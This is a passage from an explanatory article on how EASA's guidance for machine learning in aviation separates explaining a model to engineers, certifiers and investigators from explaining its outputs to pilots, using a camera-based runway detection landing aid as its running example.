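# Two meanings of explainability in aviation AI guidance: understanding the model and explaining its results to users

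## The two meanings of explainability in aviation guidance

Explainability is an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability to give people usable information about how it produces its results. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU, regards explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. EASA uses the word for two kinds of information. The first makes a machine learning model (software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from a programmer's instructions) understandable to the engineers who build it, the officials who approve it and the investigators who study it after an accident. The second shows the pilot or air traffic controller, during the task, how the system arrived at its result.

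The Visual Landing System, a landing aid from the company Daedalean, illustrates the difference. EASA uses it as a worked example in Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024). A camera on the aircraft's nose films the view ahead. A neural network finds the runway and its corners, and conventional software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the descent path. The pilot, flying a light aircraft by day in good visibility, sees the guidance on a cockpit display. The system switches its outputs off when the estimated uncertainty gets too high or the image differs too much from the training images.

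Suppose the guidance disappears during an approach even though the pilot can see the runway. The pilot wants to know why the display shows no runway, has perhaps a few seconds, and can use an answer such as "too much glare". An engineer working on the same network wants to know what it has learned to treat as a runway. It may rely on the painted markings and the edges of the tarmac, or on hangars that happened to stand beside many of the runways in the training images. Finding out can take weeks and fill a report that would not help the pilot.

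Both have good reason to ask, because errors in runway detection carry through every later step and can compromise the whole guidance system, according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) puts the tolerance for error at about two pixels. On a typical approach with a typical camera, a larger error can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

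### How aviation approves software

For large transport aircraft, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no test programme could show before approval that an aircraft meets the target. Authorities therefore closely examine how a manufacturer built the software as well as how it performs. This is called development assurance, which EASA defines as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

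Engineers write down what the aircraft function must do, break that into requirements for the system and then into finer requirements for the software, and then write the code. They trace each piece of code back to a requirement and each requirement forward to a test, so a reviewer can ask why any line is there. If code has no requirement behind it, the manufacturer has to resolve the problem, even if the code has never caused a fault.

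The worse a failure would be, the more of this work an authority expects. Airborne software gets a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where it would have no safety effect. Air traffic management has a parallel scale of software assurance levels. EASA will at first accept machine-learning components of the usual kind, which learn from labelled examples, only at level C or lower. It also does not allow these components the reductions in level that designers can sometimes obtain through system architecture. EASA's worked example rates the landing aid as able to contribute to failures up to "hazardous", which on a large aeroplane would ordinarily mean level B, above EASA's limit.

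### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A neural network has no lines of code that describe a runway. Engineers train it by running labelled images through a large formula with adjustable numbers, measuring how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusting the numbers until the difference is small. They can read all of these numbers afterwards, but they cannot identify which ones implement the requirement to find a runway in haze, because nobody wrote that requirement into any particular place.

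EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) explained that a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from its training data and learning process, which makes it hard to trace high-level requirements down to the software. A gap in the data can also become a fault in the product. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (May 2023) confirmed that the older methods still suit specifying what the system should do and putting the finished model onto aircraft hardware. Between those two stages, careful data management has to serve as a "proxy for requirements traceability".

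EASA pointed out in 2020 that nobody can say with confidence what a neural network will do with a new image. People often describe this problem as randomness, but a network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same image.

Valentin and colleagues observe that in practice the assurance of a neural network is often reduced to a score on images held back from training. They find this inadequate because DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, already holds that tests alone cannot show the absence of errors. A good score also doesn't show whether the network has learned something general or relies on a coincidence in the data. The 2020 roadmap gives a well-known example of the latter, a network that distinguished wolves from dogs in pictures fairly accurately by checking for snow in the background. No accuracy figure computed on similar pictures would have exposed this,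 so someone had to look at which features the network used.

Valentin's group tried to do this for runways. They trained a network to locate runway corners in images from four sources with visibly different looks, then broke its internal activity down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed patterns as content (runway edges, threshold markings) if they appeared about equally often in all four sources, and as style if they were tied to the look of particular sources. About 82 percent of the output's reliance was on content, which offers limited reassurance about the hangar problem. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, scored 80 percent on the same measure but made much larger errors on test images, averaging 7.4 pixels against the first version's 4.4. The measure is therefore evidence of what a network relies on, but it predicts rather little about how well the network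 performs.

EASA replaces the missing part of the chain with learning assurance. Its definition closely follows the one for development assurance, but it covers errors in "a data-driven learning process" and also requires the model to generalise to new data and hold up in adverse conditions. For the landing aid, this meant, among many other measures, that independent groups prepared the training data and the test data, and that the developers had no access to the test data while they worked. It also meant splitting the images by runway so that the test included runways the network had not seen.

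All such work requires a defined operational design domain (ODD), the range and distribution of conditions in which the machine learning component should work. For the landing aid, these conditions include altitude, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the camera image. Developers use the ODD to decide what training data to collect, and the system can check its inputs against it in flight. If the landing aid fails to find the runway, one possible reason is that the image is outside the ODD.

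Learning assurance and explainability depend on each other. EASA calls explainability "impractical" without learning assurance, which seems right, because there is little point in explaining the outputs of a model that nobody has grounds to rely on. But EASA also concedes that learning assurance may leave the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, too opaque. Explainability for engineers is largely meant to reduce that opacity.

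### The definition and the distinction

In Issue 02, EASA defines AI explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time. The definition is deliberately broad and does not specify who "the human" is. What counts as relevant, detailed enough or timely depends on who that is.

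A short note after the definition distinguishes explainability, which is a capability, from an explanation, which is a piece of information that the capability produces. If the landing display shows a message that it has withdrawn guidance because the image is too dark, that message is an explanation. The explainability lies in the monitoring, thresholds and display design that can produce such messages when needed. The distinction matters for approval because a certifier (the authority's specialist who decides whether a system may be approved) can examine how the messages are produced and a sample of them, but cannot inspect in advance every message that pilots will see.

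EASA then divides explainability according to who needs it and for what. Development and post-ops (after operations) explainability is the "information required to make an ML model interpretable for the users", where ML means machine learning. Operational explainability is understandable information for the end user on "how the system came to its results". From here on, "development explainability" refers to the first kind. Operational explainability also applies outside flying, since a maintenance engineer who uses an AI tool to plan inspections is an end user too.

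The two phrases are easy to misread because "users" in the first excludes pilots. EASA uses "end user" for the person who ultimately works with the system, as distinct from users who support or maintain it.

The two meanings differ in what they explain as well as in their audience. The first concerns only the model, which here is the trained network that finds the runway. The second concerns the whole system, which also includes the camera, the software that prepares the images, the filter that smooths the position from frame to frame, the monitors and the display. A runway can go missing from the display because the network failed to find it or because a monitor rejected a correct output. A complete explanation of the network would not show which of these had happened, yet a pilot may need to know that and nothing about how the network works.

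The two kinds also differ in timing. EASA's overview of the framework describes them in almost identical words, except that only the operational kind has to come "with appropriate timing". An engineer can wait for an analysis to finish, but a correct explanation that arrives late is useless to a pilot on final approach. It may even be harmful if it draws the pilot's eyes down to the display.

### How much explanation, and for which systems

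The two kinds also grow with different things. Development explainability applies whatever role the AI plays, and EASA expects its depth to depend mainly on criticality, that is, on how serious a failure would be. Operational explainability depends heavily on how much authority passes from the human to the system. EASA measures this on a scale of AI levels:

- At Level 1 the system assists and the human decides and acts. Level 1A systems supply or analyse information, while Level 1B systems support a decision, for instance by proposing a diversion airport.
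- At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions itself under the full oversight of the end user, who can override it at any time. In Level 2A the division of tasks follows a fixed pattern. In Level 2B human and system can reassign tasks between them as the situation changes.
- At Level 3 the system has full authority to decide and act, with a human monitoring remotely (3A) or not involved at all (3B). Issue 02 does not yet give guidance for this level.

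EASA sees no need for special explanations to the end user at Level 1A, because using such a system differs little from using existing equipment and the ordinary rules on flight deck design already apply. The need begins at Level 1B. AI level and assurance level are separate scales, so a system can be low on one and high on the other. The landing aid, for example, belongs to Level 1A because it only displays information, but its failure could be hazardous. Its engineers must therefore produce extensive evidence, even though the pilot strictly needs no new explanations. Connecting the same network to an autopilot would move it to Level 2 or higher, where the pilot would need them.

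The prototype display in the worked example still gives the pilot an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners drawn on it, next to a measure of uncertainty. If the corners sit precisely on the runway, the guidance will be accurate, and EASA's text calls this a powerful explanation of the quality of the output. It is probably a good aid, but it helps the pilot check whether the network is right, not understand how the network reached its answer. An engineer looking for the hangar problem would learn very little from it, because the network can place the corners correctly for the wrong reason.

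### From one building block to two

EASA's 2020 roadmap covered both meanings of explainability but did not yet name them separately. It proposed explainability as one of four "building blocks" for trustworthy AI. EASA called it "resolutely human-centric" and illustrated it with the wolves in the snow, which is an engineer's problem. In the same passage, EASA asked what explainability could mean beyond image recognition, particularly in decision-making, and predicted that the answer would involve a good deal of work on human-machine interfaces and human factors (the study of how people perform with equipment and procedures).

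EASA first named the two types of explainability in December 2021, in Issue 01 of its concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. It drew "a clear distinction" between them but covered both in a single explainability chapter. Issue 01 described the second type as information for "the user", which Issue 02 narrowed to "the end user". Issue 01 also named three groups of people whose roles create the need for explanation. Issue 02 added a fourth, the authorities that approve systems, and added support for certification and oversight to the purposes of development explainability.

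EASA's consultation draft of Issue 02 then moved development explainability into a chapter on AI assurance, next to learning assurance, and operational explainability into a chapter on human factors. Roadmap 2.0 later applied the same split to the building blocks, widening the explainability block into "human factors for AI" and moving half of its original content elsewhere. The final Issue 02 kept this structure; the trade outlet AINonline (2024) reported its publication on 7 March 2024. EASA's stated reason for the change was the arrival of Level 2. Once a system shares tasks with a pilot, explanation is only one of several human factors questions, along with how the two communicate and how the pilot catches errors.

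The move changes what each kind of explainability is for. Under AI assurance, an explanation of the model is evidence about a product. It goes into the file that supports approval, and a certifier can ask whether it is true of the model and whether someone else could reproduce it. Since the guidance covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval, the evidence stays valid as long as the model does not change. Under human factors, explainability is a property of an interface. It varies with the user's training and workload, so assessing it means having pilots or controllers use the interface. An applicant could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by analysing the network thoroughly but giving users a confusing display, or by building a clear display for a network that relies on the wrong features, such as hangars.

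The two kinds of explainability still overlap in the details of the guidance. Both chapters number their objectives in one series with the prefix EXP because they were once a single chapter. The objectives that require a measure of confidence in the model's output and a check that inputs stay within the ODD are on the assurance side, although the pilot may see their results. EASA also states that the methods used for development explainability may serve operational explainability. The framework separates information by its purpose and the standard for judging it, so the same measurement can appear on both sides.

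### The standing of the concept paper

None of this is binding law. In the foreword to Issue 02, EASA describes the contents as a first set of usable objectives that is not "definitive or detailed guidance", and says that following it does not guarantee approval. An objective states what an applicant should achieve. EASA pairs many of the objectives with an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is a way of meeting the objective that it expects to accept. For some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels of criticality, no such means exists yet.

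The concept paper still matters in practice because EASA can refer to it in the documents it uses to settle open questions with the applicant in a particular certification project, and companies read it as advance notice of what the agency will ask for. When EASA published Issue 02, it announced that a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, would turn the anticipated guidance into general rules and acceptable means of compliance, adapted to each field of aviation. A formal rule proposal followed in 2025, and a further draft of the concept paper in 2026.

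## What engineers, certifiers, investigators and pilots each need to know

EASA lists four groups of people who need explanations for their work. Systems engineers, software engineers and data scientists develop an AI application. Certification authorities and national supervisory authorities approve it. Flight crews and air traffic controllers work with it. Maintenance staff and safety investigators later analyse what it did.

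Engineers, certifiers, pilots and investigators would use an explanation of the same fault differently. Suppose the landing aid does rely on hangars and misplaces the runway corners at an airfield that has none. An engineer has to decide whether to collect new images, retrain the network or tighten the monitors. A certifier has to decide whether to approve the system, perhaps only for certain airfields. A pilot on approach has to decide whether to keep following the guidance or land by eye. If there is an accident, an investigator has to work out what caused it and what to recommend.

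EASA notes that the time available for an explanation depends on who receives it, but gives no figures and does not list the harms for each group. The times and harms in this table are therefore estimates based on each group's work.

| Who | Decision the explanation serves | Time to read it | Expertise to assume | Harm if it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and data scientists | What to change in the data, the model or the monitors | Days to months | Machine learning, often with less knowledge of flying | They repair the wrong thing and the fault reaches every aircraft |
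| Certifiers | Whether the evidence supports approval, and with what limits | Weeks to months | Safety assessment; knowledge of machine learning varies | They approve a system with a hidden fault or refuse a sound one |
| Pilots and controllers | Whether to follow, question or override an output | Seconds when busy, minutes when not | The operation and their training on the system | They follow a bad output or discard a good one |
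| Maintenance staff | Whether the system is faulty and what to repair | Hours, often overnight between flights | Aircraft equipment and test procedures | They return a faulty system to service or replace a working part |
| Safety investigators | What caused an event and what would prevent another | Months | Accident investigation, with specialists to call on | They recommend the wrong remedy and the cause remains |

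Certifiers and investigators have plenty of time, but many will never have trained a neural network. EASA therefore expects the applicant to list everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training and skills, and to describe what each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains after training, and support the case that the model has no unintended behaviour.

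A wrong explanation often does more damage than no explanation, because people notice when one is missing. A pilot whose display goes blank looks out of the window, but a pilot who sees "too much glare" when the camera is failing may wait for the guidance to come back once the sun is off the lens. Similarly, certifiers can ask for an analysis that is missing from the file, but they may have no way to spot one that misdescribes the network.

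### EASA's table of needs

EASA summarises the needs in a table with two columns. The column for development and post-operation has eight entries:

- develop the trustworthiness of the system
- establish causal relationships between the model's input and output
- find the boundaries of the model and help to fix it
- expose undesirable bias in the data or the model
- let the relevant people identify and explain errors, or poor performance in parts of the input space
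- support certification and oversight
- support continuous analysis of the system's behaviour
- support the investigation of accidents and incidents

The operation column has only three items. Explanations should help build end users' trust, and help them anticipate what the AI will do and understand its actions and decisions.

EASA groups developers, certifiers and investigators together because they largely share the same motivations. All of them want a very detailed view of how the system works internally, while end users want explanations suited to the operation. This grouping is a reasonable guide to how much detail people need. Evidence that the network relies on hangars, for example, would interest the engineer, the certifier and the investigator, and the applicant could produce it once for all three. The grouping is less useful for distinguishing their purposes, because the last three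 entries name a job (certifying, monitoring, investigating) without indicating what kind of explanation the job requires.

The entry on trust is also awkward. EASA points out that a malfunction warning will not increase the end user's trust, yet such a warning is among the most useful things a pilot can receive. Pilots need to be able to tell when to trust the system and when to trust it less.

### Other ways to divide the audience

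Much of the table comes from an earlier white paper, which EASA cites. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists eight purposes of explanation, and three of them reappear almost word for word in EASA's first column. Engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries wrote it under DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French-Canadian research programme. Guillaume Soudain, who wrote EASA's concept paper, was one of the white paper's reviewers.

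Delseny and colleagues wanted explanations to let end users identify faults in the model, whereas EASA gives this job to "the relevant stakeholders" and places it under development and post-operation. But a pilot who sees the corners drawn beside the runway has identified a fault, and may be the only person who can act on it in time. EASA's table also omits the white paper's check that the model respects privacy rules.

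The white paper divides the audience into three profiles: regular users, model developers and external entities such as regulators. Regular users need information that is easy to interpret, with few details of the processing. Developers need precise information about how inputs relate to outputs, because they have to validate the model. EASA groups regulators with developers. Regulators want enough insight to be confident in the design, and they may also ask the applicant to demonstrate that regular users get adequate explanations.

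How much insight regulators need is less settled than EASA's grouping suggests. Delseny and colleagues listed "to what extent explainability is needed for certification" as an open challenge. EASA's statement that certifiers want a very detailed view of the inner function is therefore better read as a working assumption than as a finding. A certifier might reasonably prefer strong test evidence and a reliable monitor to a long analysis of the network's internal features.

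The white paper also distinguishes end users by their tasks. An operator who takes over from an automated system must quickly grasp the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the system could not solve and the available actions. Understanding the model's internal logic is unnecessary for this and may be counterproductive. A doctor who reviews a machine's diagnosis, by contrast, must know why the system preferred it to the alternatives.

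Investigators have no profile of their own in the white paper, but their work appears in its discussion of fully autonomous systems. After a catastrophic failure, someone has to find the root cause and the scope of the failure, meaning the other situations in which it could happen. This scope is hard to establish for a trained model because training sets the boundaries of the fault, and no design document records them.

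A finer division comes from outside aviation. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, proposed six roles, and one person can hold several of them:

- Creators build or own the system.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions informed by those outputs.
- Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training.
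- Examiners test, audit or investigate the system.

The distinction between operators and executors matters most for aviation, because EASA's "end user" covers both. In Tomsett and colleagues' loan example, a clerk runs the software and tells the customer the result, but senior staff have set the rule that turns a score into a decision. Similarly, one maintenance engineer might run a corrosion prediction tool and pass the result to a colleague who decides which aircraft to open up. The colleague would never see the screen, so any explanation would have to still make sense when passed on. The roles can be hard to assign even in simple cases. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor in a medical consultation is the doctor, who acts on the system's advice, or the patient, who makes the final choice of treatment.

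Tomsett and colleagues also distinguish explainability, which concerns the causes of outputs, from transparency, which concerns the system's internal workings and training data. Creators and examiners need both. Executors who do not operate the system themselves mostly need explainability, and operators need transparency only if it helps them ask the system good questions. This gives EASA's two-way split some support from work that was not about aviation.

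But the model also separates creators from examiners, which makes sense because their interests can conflict. A company may want to restrict what outsiders see to protect its intellectual property. EASA accepts in its definition of auditability that such information need not always be openly available. A certifier and an applicant may want the same analysis, but the certifier needs it partly to check the applicant, who has an interest in a favourable answer.

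In aviation, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, named the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the investigator as stakeholders. They argued for tailoring explanations to each because people differ in what they already know about the system and use explanations for different purposes, such as debugging it, investigating an in-flight problem or assessing a prediction before acting on it. The survey therefore separates the three non-pilot groups that EASA puts in one column. It is similar to the white paper, but this only weakly confirms either, since Christophe Gabreau of Airbus co-authored both.

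### Where the two-way split strains

The introduction to EASA's text lists maintenance staff with safety investigators, while the chapter on operational explainability lists the maintenance engineer with pilots and controllers. These lists are consistent because the engineer's role depends on the system involved. An engineer who examines a landing aid that keeps dropping out is analysing an AI system, while one who uses an AI tool to look for damage in a rudder is an end user of that tool.

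In one of EASA's worked examples, the end user, a maintenance inspector, would also do part of a developer's work. Portable test equipment takes infrared pictures of an aircraft's composite structure, and a model marks suspicious areas and classifies the damage. The inspector then decides whether the part is sound, has damage within allowable limits, or needs repair or a closer look. Maintenance organisations already calibrate such equipment against test pieces with known defects, and EASA extends this practice to machine learning. The inspector would train the model on a data set defined by the aircraft manufacturer, then show that it classifies all the standard samples correctly. If the model misses a sample, the inspector needs to know whether the training, the camera or the sample is at fault, which an output such as "possible water in the honeycomb, high confidence" does not explain.

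Some end users in the same field have plenty of time. In EASA's corrosion example, a model uses records of where an aircraft has flown, the weather, the de-icing fluid and the cargo to predict which parts are likely to be corroding. It could send the maintenance planner a weekly report or raise an alert when an area crosses a threshold. A planner with a weekly report can spend an afternoon on the reasons for one prediction, which is closer to an analyst's position than to a pilot's.

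An airline's safety department is a different sort of difficulty. Its staff do not fly with the system or design it. EASA distinguishes three uses for data recorded in operation:

- The organisation that uses the system monitors whether its people use it safely, for instance through the flight data monitoring that some large aeroplanes must have.
- The applicant checks whether the system still performs as expected, for instance whether real inputs have drifted away from the ODD.
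- Accident investigators reconstruct what happened.

All three fall under development explainability. EASA groups them together because of their interest in how the network works internally, but the airline's analysts may have little interest in that. They want to know how often guidance disappears, at which airports, and whether crews respond properly. Elsewhere, EASA asks that they get timely access to the data, tools that make it readable, and the ability to look for trends over long periods. This case suggests that development explainability is partly a catch-all category for people who are not end users.

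Certifiers have to examine evidence about the model and also judge whether a message such as "too much glare" is accurate and whether pilots will understand it in time. They cannot tell from the documents alone whether pilots will understand it, because someone who has studied the whole file will probably understand a terse warning that would puzzle a tired pilot.

An investigator has to explain why the network misplaced the runway's corners on one particular approach. A general account of how it finds runways may be useful background. EASA expects the recording to be detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with the end user, and to reveal where cooperation between them broke down. That may require images of the crew's actions or recordings of their voices. The investigation also has to cover operational explainability, since a misleading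 message on the display may have contributed to the accident. EASA is referring to the official safety investigation, which aims to prevent future accidents, not to establish individual responsibility.

Tomsett and colleagues add a strict condition for such work: the system must either store its explanations alongside its decisions or be able to regenerate them later exactly as they were. This could be very demanding for a model that keeps learning in service. EASA's present guidance avoids most of the problem by covering only frozen models, so an investigator with the recorded inputs and the right software version can run the model again. Even then, a reconstructed explanation is reliable evidence of what the pilot saw only if the method gives the same result every time. The investigator must then look beyond the single event, because a recommendation for the fleet depends on the scope that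 Delseny's group describes. For example, if reflections from a wet runway displaced one corner, the investigator also needs to consider other wet runways.

Some people who need explanations fit on neither side of this division. EASA plans a worked example on AI that assesses training performance. If such a tool graded a trainee pilot, the instructor would presumably be the end user. The trainee would be what EASA's glossary calls a "subject", a person affected by the system, and would want to know the reason for a poor grade. The table of needs doesn't cover that interest, but Tomsett's "decision-subject" role does, since it describes someone who wants an explanation in order to understand or challenge a decision.

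EASA concludes that a fully autonomous Level 3B system needs no end-user explanations because it has no end user. This is becoming a practical matter, as the draft Issue 03 that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August covers operations in which the human end user is remote or absent. At the other end of the scale, EASA's 2026 list of AI levels includes a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without direct end-user interaction or any link to decision-making. Someone still needs development explainability in both cases. But an aircraft with nobody on board would still share the sky with other traffic, and a controller might well need to know why it had turned.

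### Person, task or moment

Research outside aviation gives two reasons not to tie explanations to a fixed type of person. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a framework for describing the people who need interpretable models, criticises earlier schemes for treating roles as fairly static and for confusing what people know with what they need. It gives the example of an auditor who may want the same detail about individual cases as a developer, despite knowing less about machine learning. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed practitioners and identified three roles: builders, breakers and consumers of models. Their tasks and strategies changed as a project moved from conception through building to deployment.

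A pilot who asks for a fuller explanation ten minutes after the system acts is still an end user, not an investigator, and EASA provides for such requests. So despite the label "post-ops", timing does not mark EASA's boundary either. Timing still matters a great deal, because time pressure limits how much a person can absorb.

The two kinds of explainability are best distinguished by the tasks they support. Operational explainability serves people who use a system's output to do their own work, while development explainability serves people who examine the system. A test pilot on a certification flight, for example, may have the same licence, display and few seconds to respond as an airline pilot, but is there to find out whether the system is fit for use. The test pilot therefore needs both the explanation on the display and, after landing, the engineering data behind it.

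EASA already applies this principle to end users. For each output, the applicant has to work out the need for explanation from the tasks that output serves. For everyone else, the applicant starts from a list of stakeholders and describes what each one needs. If the applicant started from tasks there too, the airline's safety analyst would be separated from the data scientist, and the inspector who trains a damage detector would be on both lists.

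## Explaining the model to engineers, certifiers and investigators

EASA sets nine objectives for development explainability, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. EXP-01 and EXP-02 cover the stakeholders and their needs. Under EXP-03, the applicant has to identify and document methods that meet those needs. The remaining six cover measures of confidence, monitors and recorded data. EXP-03 is therefore the only objective that requires an explanation of the model in the everyday sense. It is also the loosest, because EASA sets no standard that the results must reach.

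### What explanations of the model should support

EXP-02 contains the three minimum goals: a stronger input-output link, detection of remaining bias and absence of unintended behaviour.

For a camera-based runway detector such as the landing aid, a stronger input-output link means knowing which parts of the image determine where the network places each runway corner. Engineers can test this by blurring one feature at a time. If the corners don't move when the threshold markings are blurred but jump when the hangars are, the network depends on the hangars.

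Bias here means a systematic error, not unfairness to people. EASA wants applicants to look for it in the trained model, in the inference model (the version converted to run on aircraft hardware), or in both. Suppose the detector misplaces runway corners by 2 pixels on most images but by 12 on images of snow-covered runways, which make up 2 percent of the test set. The average error would be only 2.2 pixels, which would hide the much larger error on snow.

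An error caused by a shortage of similar training images does more damage in flight than a random error of the same size. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from a project that EASA and Daedalean ran from July 2020 to May 2021, explains why. Random errors differ from one video frame to the next, so the software that smooths the position can average them out. If the training set has few images of snowy runways, however, an error on a snowy runway tends to persist because the next frame shows the same runway. The smoothing then produces a steady but wrong position.

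Unintended behaviour is harder to look for, because nobody knows in advance what it will be. Daedalean found that a network for spotting other aircraft had identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotors rest on a roughly cone-shaped part. A runway detector might make the same kind of mistake with a straight road or a taxiway. Explanation methods can expose such behaviours one at a time, but they cannot show that none remain, so an applicant can only make their "absence" more plausible.

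### Methods for looking at the whole network

EXP-03 covers output-level methods, which explain a single result, and item-level methods, which describe the trained network itself. Saliency maps, for example, are output-level methods that mark the influential parts of an image. EASA names three item-level methods for convolutional networks, a common type for image tasks, and refers applicants to CoDANN II for the details.

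A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a high value wherever the patch under it matches the filter's pattern. The resulting map of values, called activations, becomes the input to the next layer of filters. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger shapes.

Filter visualisation displays a network's weights as pictures. It works in the first layer because each filter there has three channels, which correspond to the red, green and blue of the image. Cima and colleagues show the 32 first-layer filters of an aircraft detector, each seven pixels square. Noisy patterns can indicate that a network needs more training, although clean patterns do not show that it has had enough. The method does not work in deeper layers, where filters have too many channels to show in a colour picture. For example,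 the fifth layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network, has 384 filters that are three pixels wide and 256 channels deep. A certifier could learn from first-layer filters that a runway detector is undertrained, but not whether it relies on hangars to recognise runways.

To find maximally activating inputs, engineers run a large set of images through the network, record one quantity for each image and keep the images with the highest values. The quantity may be one activation, the average of a group of activations, or the network's confidence that it has found a runway. If the top images for an activation all show threshold markings, the activation is probably related to markings. If they all show hangars, the engineers have something to investigate. But when two things nearly always appear together, the images cannot show which of them caused the high value. The method is also limited to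 images that have already been collected. CoDANN II adds that ordinary testing should already have caught any errors the method finds.

Generative methods build an image instead of searching for one. Engineers choose a quantity g inside the network, start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels in whichever direction raises g. This resembles training, except that the image changes while the weights stay fixed. A penalty R discourages unnatural images, so the result is

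x₀ = the image x that maximises g(x) − R(x)

If engineers generate an image to maximise the network's confidence that it shows a runway, with a simple penalty on large pixel values, the result might be full of hangar shapes. That image would give a certifier much more direct evidence that the network uses hangars to recognise runways than a photograph of a runway with hangars beside it would, because the procedure adds hangars only if they raise the network's confidence.

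An image without hangars is much weaker evidence, because the calculation has no unique solution and a change of settings can produce a very different image. Researchers also usually publish the images that are easiest to interpret. Stray objects can appear for unrelated reasons. When Daedalean generated an image for "background" at one location, a small helicopter-like object appeared there because detections elsewhere in the image had affected the calculation. A certifier would want to know how many images the applicant generated and how it chose the ones in the file.

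Cima and colleagues conclude that filter pictures and generated images are sanity checks that may uncover faulty behaviour but do not guarantee correct behaviour. They suggest treating all such methods as a statistical test. The starting assumption would be that the network uses its data in a way that does not match the conditions of operation, and the applicant would have to gather enough evidence to reject it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the applicant. But they do not say how much evidence is enough, and it is hard to see how to get a number from a few dozen pictures.

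### What newer research can do

The older pictures are hard to interpret partly because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to identify the parts of a network that carry out its computation, have developed ways to separate these responses. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that engineers train to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

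Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2 percent accuracy. The network's last feature layer divides each image into 49 patches and represents each patch as 768 numbers. The autoencoder rewrote these numbers in terms of 8,192 features. For each of the 100 strongest features, Sharma collected the 50 patches that activated it most.

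Some features were easy to name, such as the cabin windows of airliners or the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were mixed. One responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s. A similar feature in a runway network, active only for the markings of one airport, would suggest that the network had memorised that airport. Pictures of what activates a feature cannot show whether the network uses it. To test this, Sharma proposed setting the feature to zero, passing the altered activity through the rest of the network, and comparing the effect with that of zeroing a random feature. Each patch covers a seventh of the image's width, which is too coarse to be much help in a task with a tolerance of two pixels.

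Valentin and colleagues, who sorted a runway network's activity into 512 patterns of content and style, also used these patterns to build a check that could run in flight. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish images with a runway from crops of the same images that left out all four runway corners. Its only input was the list of patterns active in each image. It used 34 of the 512 patterns and reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means that a random image with a runway scored higher than a random image without one about 96 percent of the time. About 78 percent of the patterns it used were content patterns.

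Engineers can now build an accurate check out of internal parts that a certifier can inspect one by one, which was not possible with filter pictures. But detecting whether a runway is in the picture is much easier than detecting that a corner is three pixels off. The labels are also less reliable than they sound. The researchers split the patterns at the median, so half of them would count as content whatever the network had learned. And if all four image sources mostly showed clear skies, a pattern that responds to clear sky would count as content too.

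### Confidence and calibration

Under EXP-04, a system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in the model's output. Many networks already produce a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. In classifiers it usually comes from the softmax function, which rescales raw scores so that they are positive and add up to 1. This rescaling doesn't ensure that the number is accurate. It can serve as a probability only if the network is calibrated, meaning that outputs with a confidence of 0.7 are right about 70 percent of the time. Cima and colleagues note that researchers found neural networks well calibrated in 2005, but that by 2017 this no longer held for larger networks with newer training techniques.

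The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total number of outputs, acc(b) is the share of outputs in bin b that are correct, and conf(b) is their average stated confidence.

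Suppose a runway detector makes 1,000 detections at a stated confidence of 0.95 and gets 900 right. It makes another 500 at 0.70 and gets 350 right. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.90, which is 0.05 below its stated confidence. The second has an accuracy of 0.70, so it has no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is (1,000/1,500) × 0.05 + (500/1,500) × 0, or about 0.033.

A certifier should look at the bins as well as the total. In this example, the detector is overconfident where people are most likely to rely on it, with 100 errors where the stated confidence implies 50. The ECE would be the same if the detector were underconfident by the same amount. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidence figure is useful. If the detector gave every detection a confidence of 0.833, its ECE would be almost zero, because 1,250 of the 1,500 are right, but nobody could use the figure to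 tell good detections from bad ones.

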